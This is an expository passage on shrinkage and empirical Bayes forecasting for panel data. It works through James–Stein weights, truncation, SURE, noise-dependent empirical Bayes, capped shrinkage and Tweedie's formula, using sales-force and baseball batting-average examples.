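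The formula gives a weight of −3.5, which implies an impossible negative variance. With that weight, the manager would forecast 5.5 for the best seller and 12.5 for the worst. The James–Stein constant gives −0.5, which also reverses the order of the staff. Taking the positive part sets the weight to 0, so the forecast is 9 for everyone. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, call this truncation clearly preferable and cite proofs that it lowers the total expected error for every set of true levels.

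Negative estimates are common in small panels. If four salespeople come from the population with λ² = 2 and v = 1, and the manager knows v, the estimate is negative 20% of the time, even though the variance of the real differences is twice that of the noise. With ten people the chance is below 4%, and with 100 it is negligible. If people do not differ, the estimate is negative in 61% of four-person panels and in slightly more than half of large ones.

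Truncation matters more than the constant in such small panels. With four units, W = 2/3 and v = 1 known, truncation lowers the excess error of the moment weight from 1.25 to 0.87 and that of the James–Stein weight from 0.92 to 0.89. The truncated moment weight is therefore slightly better, despite its "wrong" constant. This is not true for every W. When W is 0.9, the truncated moment weight only ties with the own mean, while the James–Stein guarantee still holds.

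Truncating the weight to 0 is still crude, because it treats the four people in the southern branch as identical when the data only fail to show a difference. Two of the three common alternatives to the moment estimator also give a weight of 0 here.

Maximum likelihood picks the values of μ, λ² and σ² that make the observed panel most probable, assuming normal distributions. It allows only λ² ≥ 0, so its estimate of λ² is never negative. When every unit has the same T, that estimate is S/N − v̂, or 0 if that is negative. Dividing by N does not correct for having estimated μ, so the estimate is too small on average and is zero more often than the estimate from the moment recipe.

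Restricted maximum likelihood uses only the part of the data that does not depend on μ, which restores the divisor N − 1. In a panel with equal T, it gives exactly the truncated moment estimate, which is 0.55 for the northern branch and 0 for the southern one.

The third approach puts a prior distribution on the between-unit variance, or adds an equivalent penalty to the likelihood. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, propose a default penalty for cases where a variance of zero is implausible. In its simplest form, it adds log λ to the log-likelihood. Because log λ goes to minus infinity as λ approaches zero, the maximum can never be at zero. When maximum likelihood gives an estimate of zero, theirs is about one standard error above zero, which is still consistent with the data. They report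 that their method estimates the model parameters better than either form of maximum likelihood, and the penalty loses its influence as the number of groups grows.

For the southern branch, holding v̂ at 3 and adding the penalty to the restricted likelihood gives λ̂² = 1.89 and a weight of 0.39. The penalty also raises the estimate for the northern branch, where there was no problem to fix, giving λ̂² = 9 and a weight of 0.75.

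| Method | Weight, northern branch | Forecast for Ben | Weight, southern branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.40 | 10.20 | 0 |
| Moments or restricted maximum likelihood | 0.55 | 10.65 | 0 |
| Restricted likelihood with penalty | 0.75 | 11.25 | 0.39 |
| James–Stein with positive part | 0.85 | 11.55 | 0 |

A full Bayesian calculation averages over the possible values of λ² instead of picking one. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* finds that, with many units and only an intercept in the model, the posterior mean of 1 − W is close to (N − 3)v/S, which has the same constant as James–Stein. The posterior mode replaces N − 3 with N − 5, which makes the estimate negative with four units. Both approximations need a large N, and then the choice between them hardly matters.

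For a sales force, the penalty seems the more sensible default when N is below about ten, since we can assume that salespeople differ. If the units might be identical, as with several machines of one model, a method that always returns a positive weight loses some accuracy.

### Leaving the noise in the between-unit variance

Another way to avoid negative estimates is to skip the subtraction in step 4 and use the variance of the own means as the estimate of λ². This variance cannot be negative, but it is too large by v, as was the 5 that the manager of the large sales force used after one month.

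The same thing happens in the empirical Bayes forecast that Pesaran and colleagues include in their comparison of panel methods. Empirical Bayes estimates the distribution of unit effects from the panel and uses it as the prior for each unit. They take their estimator from Hsiao, Pesaran and Tahmiscioglu (1998), *Bayes Estimation of Short-run Coefficients in Dynamic Panel Data Models*. It runs a separate regression for each unit, then pulls each unit's coefficients toward the average across units. The weight depends on a between-unit covariance matrix, which they compute as the average squared deviation of the estimated coefficients from their mean, without subtracting the estimation noise.

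With only an intercept, the estimated coefficients are the own means, and the weight becomes

(variance of own means)/(variance of own means + v̂).

For the northern branch, the formula gives a weight of 5/(5 + 3) = 0.63 with divisor N, or 6.67/(6.67 + 3) = 0.69 with N − 1. These weights are too high because the formula counts the noise twice, once as noise and once as real differences between people. Subtracting the noise correctly gives (5 − 3)/5 = 0.40 and (6.67 − 3)/6.67 = 0.55.

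More units do not help. As N grows with T fixed, the weight tends to

(λ² + v)/(λ² + 2v),

which is never below 1/2. If the units do not differ at all, the right weight is 0 and the formula still gives the own mean half the weight. (In a small panel the weight can fall below 1/2 by luck. In the southern branch it is 0.14, because the own means there are closer together than the noise alone would make them.)

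The cost follows from the formula for a wrong weight in the previous section. Writing r for λ²/v, the mistake adds

v/((r + 1)(r + 2)²)

to the excess error. For the sales force with three months of data, r is 2 and the added error is 0.02, which hardly matters next to 0.67. At r = 0.2 it is 0.17, which doubles the minimum of 0.17. The weight is always between W and 1, so the forecast always beats the own mean in a large panel. But for r below about 0.41 it is worse than simply using the pooled mean. The mistake is therefore most expensive where shrinkage has the most to offer, in panels with noisy own means and small differences between units.

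This may be why the problem is easy to overlook. In both of their applications, Pesaran and colleagues find that the empirical Bayes forecast beats separate regressions for more than nine in ten series, but a rule that shrinks too little would do the same.

Their combination of separate and pooled forecasts with a common weight has the same gap. It needs an estimate of Δ, the error due to differences in the coefficients, which they compute from the squared distances between the separate and pooled estimates. They state that this estimate is consistent for fixed T when the predictors are strictly exogenous, meaning unrelated to the noise in any period. With only an intercept, however, their printed formula tends to λ² + v instead of λ².

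The omission is harmless in long panels, because v = σ²/T goes to zero as T grows. Hsiao and colleagues derive their large-sample results for panels where N and T both grow, with T growing faster than the square root of N. Neither argument applies to a panel with three months.

There is also a practical reason for the omission. With several coefficients per unit, λ² becomes a matrix, and subtracting the noise can give some combination of coefficients a negative variance, as Stata (2003), the maker of a statistics package, explained on its mailing list. Taking the positive part is then harder than replacing one number with zero. Nocera's simulations in *Causes and Effects of Negative Definite Covariance Matrices* show that the problem is less severe when the coefficients differ a lot and the noise is small. He also finds that relying on the large-sample properties of a biased but consistent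 estimator can lead to poor inference. None of this is an obstacle with a single intercept, so a forecaster should subtract the noise and truncate at zero.

### Eighteen baseball players

In the best-known test of these formulas, Efron and Morris used the batting averages (hits divided by at-bats) of 18 major league baseball players over their first 45 official at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. The players had between 70 and 586 at-bats left.

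Efron and Morris did not choose their 18 players at random. The simple James–Stein rule requires equal variances, so they needed players with the same number of at-bats. They wanted to include Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because an extreme player should be hard to predict with a rule that pulls everyone toward the average. *The New York Times* listed him with 45 at-bats on April 26, and the other 17 were all the other players it listed with 45 in that issue or the next week's.

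This panel does not need a within-unit estimate of σ². If each at-bat is an independent trial with a fixed chance of a hit, the binomial formula gives the noise directly. That noise depends on the player's true average, so they first applied an arcsine transformation, after which the noise variance is close to 1 for everyone. On this scale S was 18.96, and the shrinkage factor was

(N − 3)/S = 15/18.96 = 0.791.

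Each player's own result therefore got a weight of 0.209, and the group average got the rest. Clemente, who had hit .400, got a forecast of .290, and Thurman Munson, who had hit .178, got .244.

The total squared error on the transformed scale was 17.56 for the players' own averages and 5.01 for the James–Stein forecasts, a ratio of 3.50. The James–Stein forecast was closer for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was one of the three exceptions because he hit .346 over the rest of the season. Munson, who hit .316, had the largest error under both forecasts.

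Efron and Morris compare the rule with the players' own averages, but a forecaster could also use the pooled mean for every player. From their published figures, that forecast has a total error of 5.66 across the 18 players. Most of the rule's improvement therefore comes from replacing the players' own averages with the pooled mean, and keeping a weight of 0.209 on each player's own average reduces the error by another 0.65.

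| Rule | Weight on the player's own result | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Own average | 1 | 17.56 |
| Noise left in the between-unit variance (divisor N) | 0.51 | 7.0 |
| James–Stein | 0.209 | 5.01 |
| Best weight in hindsight | 0.19 | 5.0 |
| Moments (divisor N − 1) | 0.10 | 5.1 |
| Group average | 0 | 5.66 |

James–Stein came very close to the best weight anyone could have chosen after seeing the whole season. The moment method halves the weight but forecasts only slightly worse, as one would expect when the error changes little near the best weight. Leaving the noise in makes the forecast worse than the group average.

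With T = 45 and W = 0.209, the formula W = T/(T + k) gives a k of about 170 at-bats, the point at which a player's own average and the group's get equal weight. The chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* includes a version with the same number of players and their first 90 at-bats. It finds a weight of 0.34, close to the 0.35 that the formula gives with k = 170. Part of that data set is artificial, so the agreement is only a rough check. The total squared errors there, in units of batting average, are 0.0425 for the players' own averages, 0.0266 for the group average and 0.0218 for James–Stein.

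One season of 18 players cannot establish how large the gains usually are. Efron and Morris said that this was one of only three examples they considered for the article, and that the favourable results were typical of their experience. They were answering, among others, John Tukey, who had said in 1972 that savings would not exceed ten percent in practice. Both claims can be right, because the savings depend on the number of at-bats. With known variances, shrinkage saves a share 1 − W of the own mean's excess error. This share is about 79% after 45 at-bats and would fall to ten percent only after some 1,500, which is several seasons of play. The players' figures are available in the statistics language R, documented as *Batting Averages for 18 major league baseball players, 1970*.

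## Units with different noise or different lengths of history

The formulas so far apply when every salesperson has the same number of months on record and the same noise. In a real sales force, some people joined last quarter and others years ago, and some have steadier sales than others. Person i has T_i months on record and within-unit variance σ_i², so the noise variance of that person's own mean is v_i = σ_i²/T_i.

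### A separate weight for each unit

With weight w_i on the own mean, the excess error for person i is

w_i²v_i + (1 − w_i)²λ².

Each weight appears in only one person's error, so minimising the total over the staff means minimising each term separately. The calculation is the same as for the common weight, and the answer is

W_i = λ²/(λ² + σ_i²/T_i).

Suppose Finn has two months of data and Greta has ten, and both average 13. With λ² = 2, σ² = 3 and μ = 10 as before, the noise variance is 1.5 for Finn's mean and 0.3 for Greta's. The weights on their own means are therefore 0.57 and 0.87, and the forecasts are 11.7 for Finn and 12.6 for Greta. Greta's forecast is higher because ten months averaging 13 are better evidence of a high level than two.

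Individual weights can also change the ranking. If Finn had averaged 13.5 and Greta 12.5, the forecasts would be 12.0 and 12.2.

If half the staff had two months of history and half had ten, the best common weight would be 0.69, with an average excess error of 0.62. Individual weights would lower that error to 0.56, a 10% reduction.

### The matching estimate of μ

The target has to change too. With equal histories, the pooled mean was the natural estimate of μ, but with unequal histories it gives Greta five times as much weight as Finn. That would be right if people did not differ, but Greta's ten months all describe one person, so they give only limited information about the average level of the staff.

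Person i's own mean has variance λ² + v_i around μ. The unbiased weighted average with the smallest variance weights each own mean by the inverse of its variance:

μ̂ = Σ [own mean_i/(λ² + v_i)] / Σ [1/(λ² + v_i)].

Greta now counts about 1.5 times as much as Finn. If λ² is 0 and σ² is the same for everyone, the formula returns the pooled mean. If λ² is very large, it returns the plain average of the units' own means.

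Insurers know this version as the Bühlmann–Straub model, published in 1970. In that model, the noise variance v_i of a policy's average claim is a variance divided by the policy's volume, such as the number of people it covers. Since 1/(λ² + v_i) equals W_i/λ², the estimate of μ weights each policy in proportion to its credibility W_i.

The two estimates depend on each other, because μ̂ needs λ² and estimating λ² needs a centre. Brown (2008), in *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, alternates between the formula for μ̂ and

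λ̂² = [Σ (own mean_i − μ̂)² − ((N − 1)/N) Σ v_i]/(N − 1),

with 0 in place of a negative result. This is the moment recipe of the previous section with the average noise subtracted.

Suppose the northern branch's own means of 12, 10, 8 and 6 came from histories of 3, 9, 3 and 9 months, with σ² = 9. The noise variances are 3, 1, 3 and 1. Starting from the plain average of 9, the sum of squares is 20, and λ̂² = (20 − 6)/3 = 4.67. This gives μ̂ = 8.85, and a second round moves λ̂² only to 4.70. Brown also found that one round was nearly as accurate as full convergence. The weights on their own means are 0.61 for Ben and Dev and 0.82 for Carla and Eva, and the forecasts are 10.8 for Ben, 9.8 for Carla, 8.3 for Dev and 6.5 for Eva.

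### The danger of estimating each person's noise separately

The formula for W_i invites the forecaster to estimate σ_i² from person i's own months. In a short panel this is a bad idea.

Ana's months were 12, 15 and 12, so her estimated variance is 3. Suppose her colleague Leo closed 13 contracts in each of his three months. His estimated variance is 0, his weight is 1, and his forecast is 13. He may be very steady, but three similar months are quite likely by chance.

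With normal noise and T = 3, a unit's estimated noise variance divided by its true variance follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The estimate falls below a tenth of the true variance with probability 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, which is about 29 people in a sales force of 300. The weights on their own averages rise from 0.67 to more than 0.95, although their records are as noisy as everyone else's. The probability of an estimate this low is 25% with two months of history and still 1.8% with five.

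These errors make the forecasts worse even when λ² and μ are known. For the sales force, they raise the average excess error from 0.67 to 0.77. If people differ less, with λ² = 0.2, they raise it from 0.17 to 0.25, which is worse than the 0.20 from giving everyone the pooled mean.

Bad variance estimates also affect μ̂, because a few people with tiny estimated variances can dominate the average when λ̂² is small. Han, Shetty and Shkrob (2026) point out in *An Empirical Bayes Perspective on Heteroskedastic Mean Estimation* that a simple weighted average is the best estimate of a common mean when the variances are known, but that estimating the mean becomes hard when they are not.

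The simplest remedy is to pool the variance across the staff, as in the recipe for a common weight, using the sum of T_i − 1 as the divisor. The noise v_i then differs between people only because T_i does.

In a short panel, one pooled noise variance often gives better forecasts than a separate estimate for each unit, even when the true variances differ. Suppose half the staff have σ_i² = 1 and half have σ_i² = 5. With three months of data each, the average excess error is 0.60 if the forecaster knows each person's variance, 0.67 with one pooled variance, and 0.71 with separate estimates. With long histories, separate estimates do better than the pooled variance.

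The forecaster can also shrink the variances. A common formula is

σ̃_i² = (d₀s₀² + (T_i − 1)σ̂_i²)/(d₀ + T_i − 1),

where s₀² is a typical variance for the staff and d₀ is the number of observations that this typical value is worth. It follows from Bayes' rule when the noise is normal and 1/σ_i² has a gamma distribution across people. With s₀² = 3 and d₀ = 4, Leo's estimate goes from 0 to 2. His weight becomes 0.75 and his forecast 12.25, a little above Ana's 12.

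We can also estimate d₀ from the data. If everyone had the same variance σ² and three months of data, the estimates σ̂_i² would have a standard deviation equal to σ². If their spread is no larger than this, there is no evidence that people differ in noise, and d₀ should be very large, which amounts to pooling the variances. *On SURE-Type Double Shrinkage Estimation* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2016) develops rules that shrink both the means and the variances.

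### Why the James–Stein guarantee no longer applies

The usual rule for unequal noise puts an estimate of λ² into W_i. Even if the forecaster knows every v_i exactly, the James–Stein guarantee of a smaller total error than the units' own means does not carry over to this rule.

For fixed levels a_i, the average excess error is the average of

w_i²v_i + (1 − w_i)²(a_i − μ)².

If the noise is equal, everyone has the same weight, and the second term depends only on the average squared distance of the levels from the target, which we can estimate from the data. If the weights differ, the second term also depends on which people are far from the target, and a single estimate of λ² doesn't include that information.

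In one example, a large company's staff is 90% veterans with thirty months on record and 10% newcomers with three. With σ² = 3, the noise variance of a person's average is 0.1 for veterans and 1 for newcomers. All veterans have a level of 10, while half the newcomers have a level of 7 and half 13. The variance of the levels across all staff is 0.9, and the moment recipe gives the same value. Newcomers' own averages therefore get a weight of 0.47, which pulls them more than halfway to 10. The shrunken averages have an average excess error of 0.34, compared with 0.19 for the own means.

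Some rules do keep a guarantee, at a price. The direct extension of James–Stein applies one weight to everyone,

1 − (N − 3)/Σ[(own mean_i − μ̂)²/v_i],

where μ̂ weights each own mean by 1/v_i. Brown notes that the proof covers this rule if each person's squared error is divided by v_i, so that errors on people with long records count most. Without that weighting, the rule is safe only for some patterns of noise. In the example everyone's weight is 0.47. The weighted error is less than half that of the own means, but the plain average is 0.29 and still worse than 0.19.

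Other rules are designed to have a total expected squared error no higher than that of the units' own averages. Xie, Kou and Brown (2012) point out in *SURE Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Hierarchical Model* that these rules typically shrink low-noise units more than noisy ones. Few forecasters would want to pull a reliable average further toward the pooled average than a noisy one.

### Choosing λ² by minimising an estimate of the error

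Xie and colleagues keep the sensible form of the weights, w_i = λ²/(λ² + v_i), but instead of estimating λ² as a variance, they look for the value that gives the smallest forecast error.

The error at each setting depends on the unknown (a_i − μ)². The observable (own mean_i − μ)² exceeds it by v_i on average, so subtracting v_i gives an unbiased substitute. Putting this into the excess error gives

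(1/N) Σ [(1 − w_i)²(own mean_i − μ)² + (2w_i − 1)v_i],

or, written out in terms of λ²,

(1/N) Σ [(v_i/(λ² + v_i))²(own mean_i − μ)² + v_i(λ² − v_i)/(λ² + v_i)].

This is Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE. The forecaster computes it for a range of λ² values and keeps the one that gives the smallest SURE. If the target is the plain average of the units' own means instead of a known μ, the bracket needs an extra term, 2v_i(1 − w_i)/N. A third version chooses both μ and λ² to minimise SURE.

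This method, the moment recipe and maximum likelihood all choose λ² by solving an equation of the same form,

Σ g_i[(own mean_i − μ)² − (λ² + v_i)] = 0,

and differ only in how much each person counts. The moment recipe has g_i = 1. Maximum likelihood has g_i = 1/(λ² + v_i)², which favours people with little noise. Minimising the error estimate gives g_i = v_i²/(λ² + v_i)³. People with almost no noise then hardly count, because their forecasts are close to their own means whatever λ² is.

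With equal noise, g_i is the same for everyone and the three methods agree. For the veterans and newcomers they are far apart:

| Rule | Value of λ² | Weight, veterans | Weight, newcomers | Average excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own mean | – | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Moments | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| James–Stein, one weight | – | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
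| Smallest estimated error | 8.0 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.18 |

Maximum likelihood estimates λ² mostly from the veterans, whose levels do not differ, so it treats the newcomers as identical too. The estimated error is smallest at λ² = 8, which is nearly nine times the true variance of the levels across all units but close to the variance of 9 among the newcomers alone.

Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of units grows, the estimated error comes uniformly close to the actual error, so any other way of choosing λ² and μ for weights of this form can do better by at most a vanishing amount. The levels can have a distribution of any shape, subject to mild limits on their size, and can be related to the noise. The v_i must be known or estimated independently, so the method does not solve Leo's problem. Kwon's *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation of Fixed Effects in Linear Panel Data Models* (2026)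 extends the idea to unit effects that change over time.

SURE's advantage disappears when a unit's noise is unrelated to its level. In their simulations of this case, the method of moments, maximum likelihood and SURE all had the same error in large samples, and SURE was slightly worse when there were few units.

### When a unit's noise predicts its level

The usual rule uses one μ and one λ² for everybody, which assumes that a person's level is unrelated to how noisy their average is. Sales records could easily violate this assumption. If people who sell little tend to leave early, those with short histories will tend to have low levels, and pulling their averages toward the company average makes their forecasts too high.

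In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, half the units have noise variance 0.1 and levels around 2, and the other half have noise variance 0.5 and levels around 0. Forecasting each unit with its own mean gives an average excess error of 0.30, and shrinking with maximum likelihood estimates of μ and λ² gives 0.25. The best single μ and λ² give 0.19, which SURE attains in large samples. Shrinking the units in each half toward that half's mean, using that half's between-unit variance, would give 0.15.

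*Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2026) generalises this to noise that varies continuously. It starts from estimates of economic mobility for US Census tracts, which are small neighbourhoods. One measure is the chance that a Black child from a low-income family reaches the top fifth of family incomes as an adult. Tracts with many low-income Black households have larger samples and so less noisy estimates, but they also tend to be poorer and to offer less mobility. Tracts with noisier estimates therefore tend to have higher true mobility, and shrinking every tract toward one mean makes their forecasts too low.

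The raw estimate for a tract in East Richmond, California, is about five percentage points above that for one in Englewood, New Jersey. Tracts with estimates about as noisy as East Richmond's also average about five points more than tracts with estimates about as noisy as Englewood's. Both are reasons to rank East Richmond higher. The usual rule, which pulls estimates toward a common mean, ranks Englewood higher because East Richmond's estimate is noisier and is therefore pulled down further.

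In Chen's model the mean and the spread of the unit effects are both functions of the noise:

A_i = m(v_i) + λ(v_i) × τ_i,

where τ_i has mean 0, variance 1 and the same distribution for every unit. The method has three steps.

1. Regress the own means on their standard errors with a flexible curve. The fitted value is m(v_i). Then fit a second curve to the squared residuals and subtract v_i, which gives λ²(v_i).

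2. Subtract m(v_i) from each own mean and divide by λ(v_i). What remains no longer depends on the noise except through the measurement error, so standard methods can estimate the distribution of τ_i. Chen uses nonparametric maximum likelihood, which does not assume any particular shape.

3. Compute each unit's posterior mean from the estimated distribution.

If τ_i is normal, step 2 is unnecessary and the forecast is

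W_i × (own mean_i) + (1 − W_i) × m(v_i), with W_i = λ²(v_i)/(λ²(v_i) + v_i).

This is the usual weighted average of a unit's own average and a target, except that the target and the between-unit variance depend on the unit's noise. Chen reports that it forecasts almost as well as the full method. In the example of veterans and newcomers, it would give the veterans a weight of 0 and the newcomers a weight of 0.9. The excess error would be 0.09, half the lowest excess error that any single λ² can achieve.

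Chen's main test is a simulation of 15 measures of mobility, built from the Opportunity Atlas, a public data set of such estimates. The simulation does not impose the model above. Chen scores each method by how much it reduces squared error relative to the raw estimates, as a share of the reduction from the best rule for someone who knows the true distribution. Chen's full method scored over 90% for all 15 measures. Conventional empirical Bayes scored 70% on average and as low as 50% for some.

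These figures use estimates adjusted for tract characteristics such as the poverty rate. An earlier version of the article (2024) also reports results without that adjustment, with a median share of 30% for the usual rule and 87% for Chen's. In those results, the usual rule was worse than no shrinkage for several measures. Chen attributes this to weighting by precision when estimating μ and λ², which bases the target mainly on the least noisy tracts and makes it wrong for the rest.

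In a second test, Chen used the real estimates to select the most mobile third of tracts in each of the 20 largest commuting zones. Chen split each estimate into two independent noisy versions, one for choosing tracts and one for checking the choice. At the median across measures, Chen's method improved on the usual rule by 2.6 times as much as the usual rule improved on the raw estimates.

The method needs many units because it estimates two curves, where the usual rule estimates two numbers. Chen proves that its regret (its error minus that of the best rule) shrinks about as fast as any method's can under the same assumptions. The regret still shrinks more slowly than when noise and level are unrelated. The method also treats the v_i as known. With three months of data per person, the differences between people's estimated variances would mostly be due to chance. A safer version for a sales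 force pools σ² and lets the mean and spread depend on T_i.

### Batting averages in the 2005 season

Brown tested several of these rules on real forecasts. For the 567 major league players with at least 11 at-bats in the first three months of the 2005 season, he predicted batting averages for the remaining three months. Unlike the 18 players in the 1970 study, these players had very different numbers of at-bats. Pitchers, who bat rarely, averaged 25 at-bats, while the other players averaged 158.

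Brown applied a version of the arcsine transformation, which makes the noise variance 1/(4 × at-bats). To score each rule, he totaled its squared error over the players who also had at least 11 at-bats in the second half, subtracted the part due to second-half noise, and divided by the same figure for the player's own average. A score of 0.5 therefore means that, after this subtraction, the rule has half the error of the player's own average. Xie and colleagues later ran their methods on the same data.

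| Rule | All 567 players | 486 non-pitchers | 81 pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the group | 0.852 | 0.378 | 0.127 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.902 | 0.398 | 0.117 |
| Moments | 0.593 | 0.387 | 0.129 |
| James–Stein, one weight | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.164 |
| Nonparametric empirical Bayes | 0.508 | 0.372 | 0.212 |
| SURE, μ and λ² chosen together | 0.422 | 0.282 | 0.123 |
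| SURE, any weights that do not rise with noise | 0.409 | 0.261 | 0.081 |

The method in the last row uses no formula for the weights. It requires only that a noisier player never gets a larger weight, and it shrinks toward the plain average. For all players together, its error is almost a third lower than the moment rule's.

Maximum likelihood did worse than giving everyone the same forecast. Brown's explanation is that better hitters tend to get more at-bats. Pitchers hit .153 in the first half and the other players .255, and even among the other players the better hitters had more at-bats. Maximum likelihood gives most weight to players with many at-bats, whose averages lie close together, so its estimate of λ² is too small and it shrinks nearly everyone almost completely to the mean. This is a milder form of the error in the example of the veterans and newcomers.

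The ranking also depends on the score. When Brown weighted each player's squared error by first-half at-bats, the kind of score that the James–Stein guarantee covers, James–Stein came first with 0.502. Maximum likelihood improved to 0.607, about level with the moment rule's 0.626.

Among the pitchers, at-bats and batting average were unrelated, and maximum likelihood did best of the rules Brown compared. In both groups, the group's mean alone did about as well as most of the shrinkage rules. In Brown's simulations, the difference between two rules' scores for the non-pitchers varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.20, so the order of the middle rows could change in another season. The poor result for the own average was the only finding the simulations confirmed beyond doubt.

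Brown also calculated how long a record a player needs before his own average forecasts better than the mean. It is about 3.6 months for all players together, about a season and a half for non-pitchers, and more than three seasons for pitchers. Players need longer records within each group because they differ much less there than players do overall.

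## Average accuracy, accuracy for one unit, and which units to borrow from

The weights so far minimise the average error over all units. A rule with a low average error can still forecast badly for a particular salesperson, which matters to a manager deciding about that person.

### When shrinkage makes a forecast worse

Suppose a salesperson's true level lies a distance d from μ. With the oracle weight, the excess error for this person, averaged over good and bad luck, is

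W²v + (1 − W)²d².

The excess error of the own mean is v. The mix is therefore worse than the own mean when (1 − W)²d² is greater than (1 − W²)v. Dividing both sides by 1 − W and inserting the formula for W gives

d > √(2λ² + v).

For the sales force, with λ² = 2 and v = 1, the threshold is √5, or 2.24 contracts. Shrinkage makes forecasts less accurate for people whose true level is above 12.24 or below 7.76, about 11% of the staff if levels follow a normal distribution. The pooled mean is more accurate than the mix for anyone within √(λ²v/(λ² + 2v)) = 0.71 contracts of the average, about 38% of the staff. The mix has the lowest average error of the three forecasts, but it is the most accurate for only about half the staff.

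The losses can be large. The forecast for a star whose true level is 15 averages 13.3, and the excess error is 3.22 with shrinkage and 1 without it. Longer records make these losses smaller because the weight on the pooled mean falls, even though the share of people beyond the threshold rises with T, from 6% after one month toward a limit of 16%. After five years of records, the star's excess error is 0.06 with shrinkage and 0.05 without it.

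The manager knows Ana's record but not her level. Under normality, there is a 39% chance that her level is above 12.24, where shrinking is less accurate on average than not shrinking. Forecasting 12 is still better than forecasting 13, because averaged over the levels that could have produced her record, the excess error is 0.67 for a forecast of 12 and 1.67 for 13.

So if Ana is a draw from the distribution the manager uses, the forecast that is best on average is also best for her, given what he knows. This also holds for people he picks out because of their records. Liu, Moon and Schorfheide make this point about groups selected from the data, such as the units with the highest recent outcomes, in *Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models* (2018 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2020).

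The conflict arises when the distribution is wrong for Ana. Giacomini and colleagues let every unit have its own between-unit variance λ_i² and call the resulting problem the "tyranny of the majority". The common weight W then differs from the right weight W_i for that unit, and the forecast is off by

(W_i − W) × (own mean − μ).

If Ana belonged to a type of salesperson whose levels have variance 8, the right weight would be 0.89, and the common weight would put her forecast 0.67 contracts too low. For someone of the same type whose own mean is 17, the error would be 1.6 contracts.

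How much this matters depends on the decision. An insurer with thousands of policies can accept a few badly priced ones if the average error is small. Giacomini and colleagues list decisions for which accuracy on one unit matters more, including dismissing teachers, rewarding hospitals, predicting financial distress and giving personal financial advice. If a school dismisses its lowest-ranked teachers, shrinkage with a common weight doesn't change who is dismissed, because it keeps the ranking. If the school dismisses everyone below a fixed standard, shrinkage can protect a good teacher who had a bad year, but also a very poor one.

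A forecaster who worries about unusual units can limit how far shrinkage moves their estimates, estimate the distribution of unit effects more carefully, or shrink toward a more suitable target. Giacomini and colleagues instead compute each unit's weight from that unit's own history.

### Limiting how far a unit can move

In an article of 1971, Efron and Morris propose a compromise between the shrunken forecast and the own mean, because the usual rule has a high error for units far from the centre. Their limited-translation rule shrinks as usual but never moves a unit by more than a fixed amount M. It moves the own mean toward μ by whichever is smaller:

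(1 − W) × |own mean − μ| or M.

The cap can be written as M = D√((1 − W)v), where D is the number of standard deviations from μ at which the cap starts to bind. With D = 1.5, the cap affects about 13% of the staff.

The largest possible excess error for any unit, however extreme, is v + M². Without a cap there is no upper limit. The price is a higher average error. If the levels really are normal, the cap gives up this share of the reduction in error that full shrinkage achieves:

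2[(1 + D²)(1 − Φ(D)) − Dφ(D)],

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. The share is 15% for D = 1, 4.6% for D = 1.5 and 1.2% for D = 2. For the sales force, D = 1.5 means a cap of 0.87 contracts and D = 1 means a cap of 0.58.

| True level | Excess error, own mean | Full shrinkage | Cap of 0.87 | Cap of 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
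| 12 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.22 | 1.74 | 1.33 |
| Average over the staff | 1 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The looser cap almost halves the error for the star and barely raises it for the average person. It does little for someone at 13, who is beyond the threshold but not very unusual. The tighter cap helps that person too, but it raises the average person's error more.

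In a real panel, the forecaster replaces W by its estimate. For the 18 baseball players Efron and Morris studied in 1975, the weight on the group average was 0.791 and v was 1, so D = 1 gives a cap of 0.89 on their transformed scale. The cap raises Roberto Clemente's forecast from .290 to .336, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season. It also limits the adjustment for Thurman Munson, who had started with .178, which lowers his forecast from .244 to .231, further from the .316 he went on to hit. Total squared error over all 18 players falls from 5.01 to about 4.6. The improvement comes mainly from Clemente, who was deliberately chosen as an extreme case, so it is weak evidence of what a cap would do for players chosen at random.

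### Tweedie's formula

A cap protects outliers without using any information on how common they are. A panel with many units contains that information. If it has more extreme own means than a normal distribution would produce, some of the extreme units probably do have extreme levels.

Tweedie's formula, named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, turns this idea into a forecast. Let f be the density of the own means across units, and assume that the noise in the own mean is normal with variance v. Then the posterior mean of a unit's level is

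own mean + v × (slope of log f at the own mean).

The derivation takes one step. The density f(y) is the average, over the distribution of unit effects, of a normal density with mean A_i and variance v, evaluated at y. The derivative of that normal density with respect to y is the density itself times (A_i − y)/v. Averaging over units gives

f′(y) = f(y) × (E[A_i | y] − y)/v,

and solving for E[A_i | y] gives the formula. The distribution of unit effects does not appear in it. A forecaster needs only v and the density of the own means, which are observable.

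The slope indicates whether good or bad luck is more common among people with a given average. If many more people have averages slightly below 13 than slightly above, a person with 13 is more likely to be a weaker salesperson with good luck than a stronger one with bad luck, so the forecast should be below 13.

When the levels are normal, so are the own means, and the slope of log f is −(y − μ)/(λ² + v). Tweedie's formula then reduces to the familiar weighted average of the own mean and μ. At 13 the slope is −3/3 = −1, and Ana's forecast is 13 − 1 = 12. The slope steepens in proportion to the distance from μ, so the straight-line rule moves the most extreme people the furthest.

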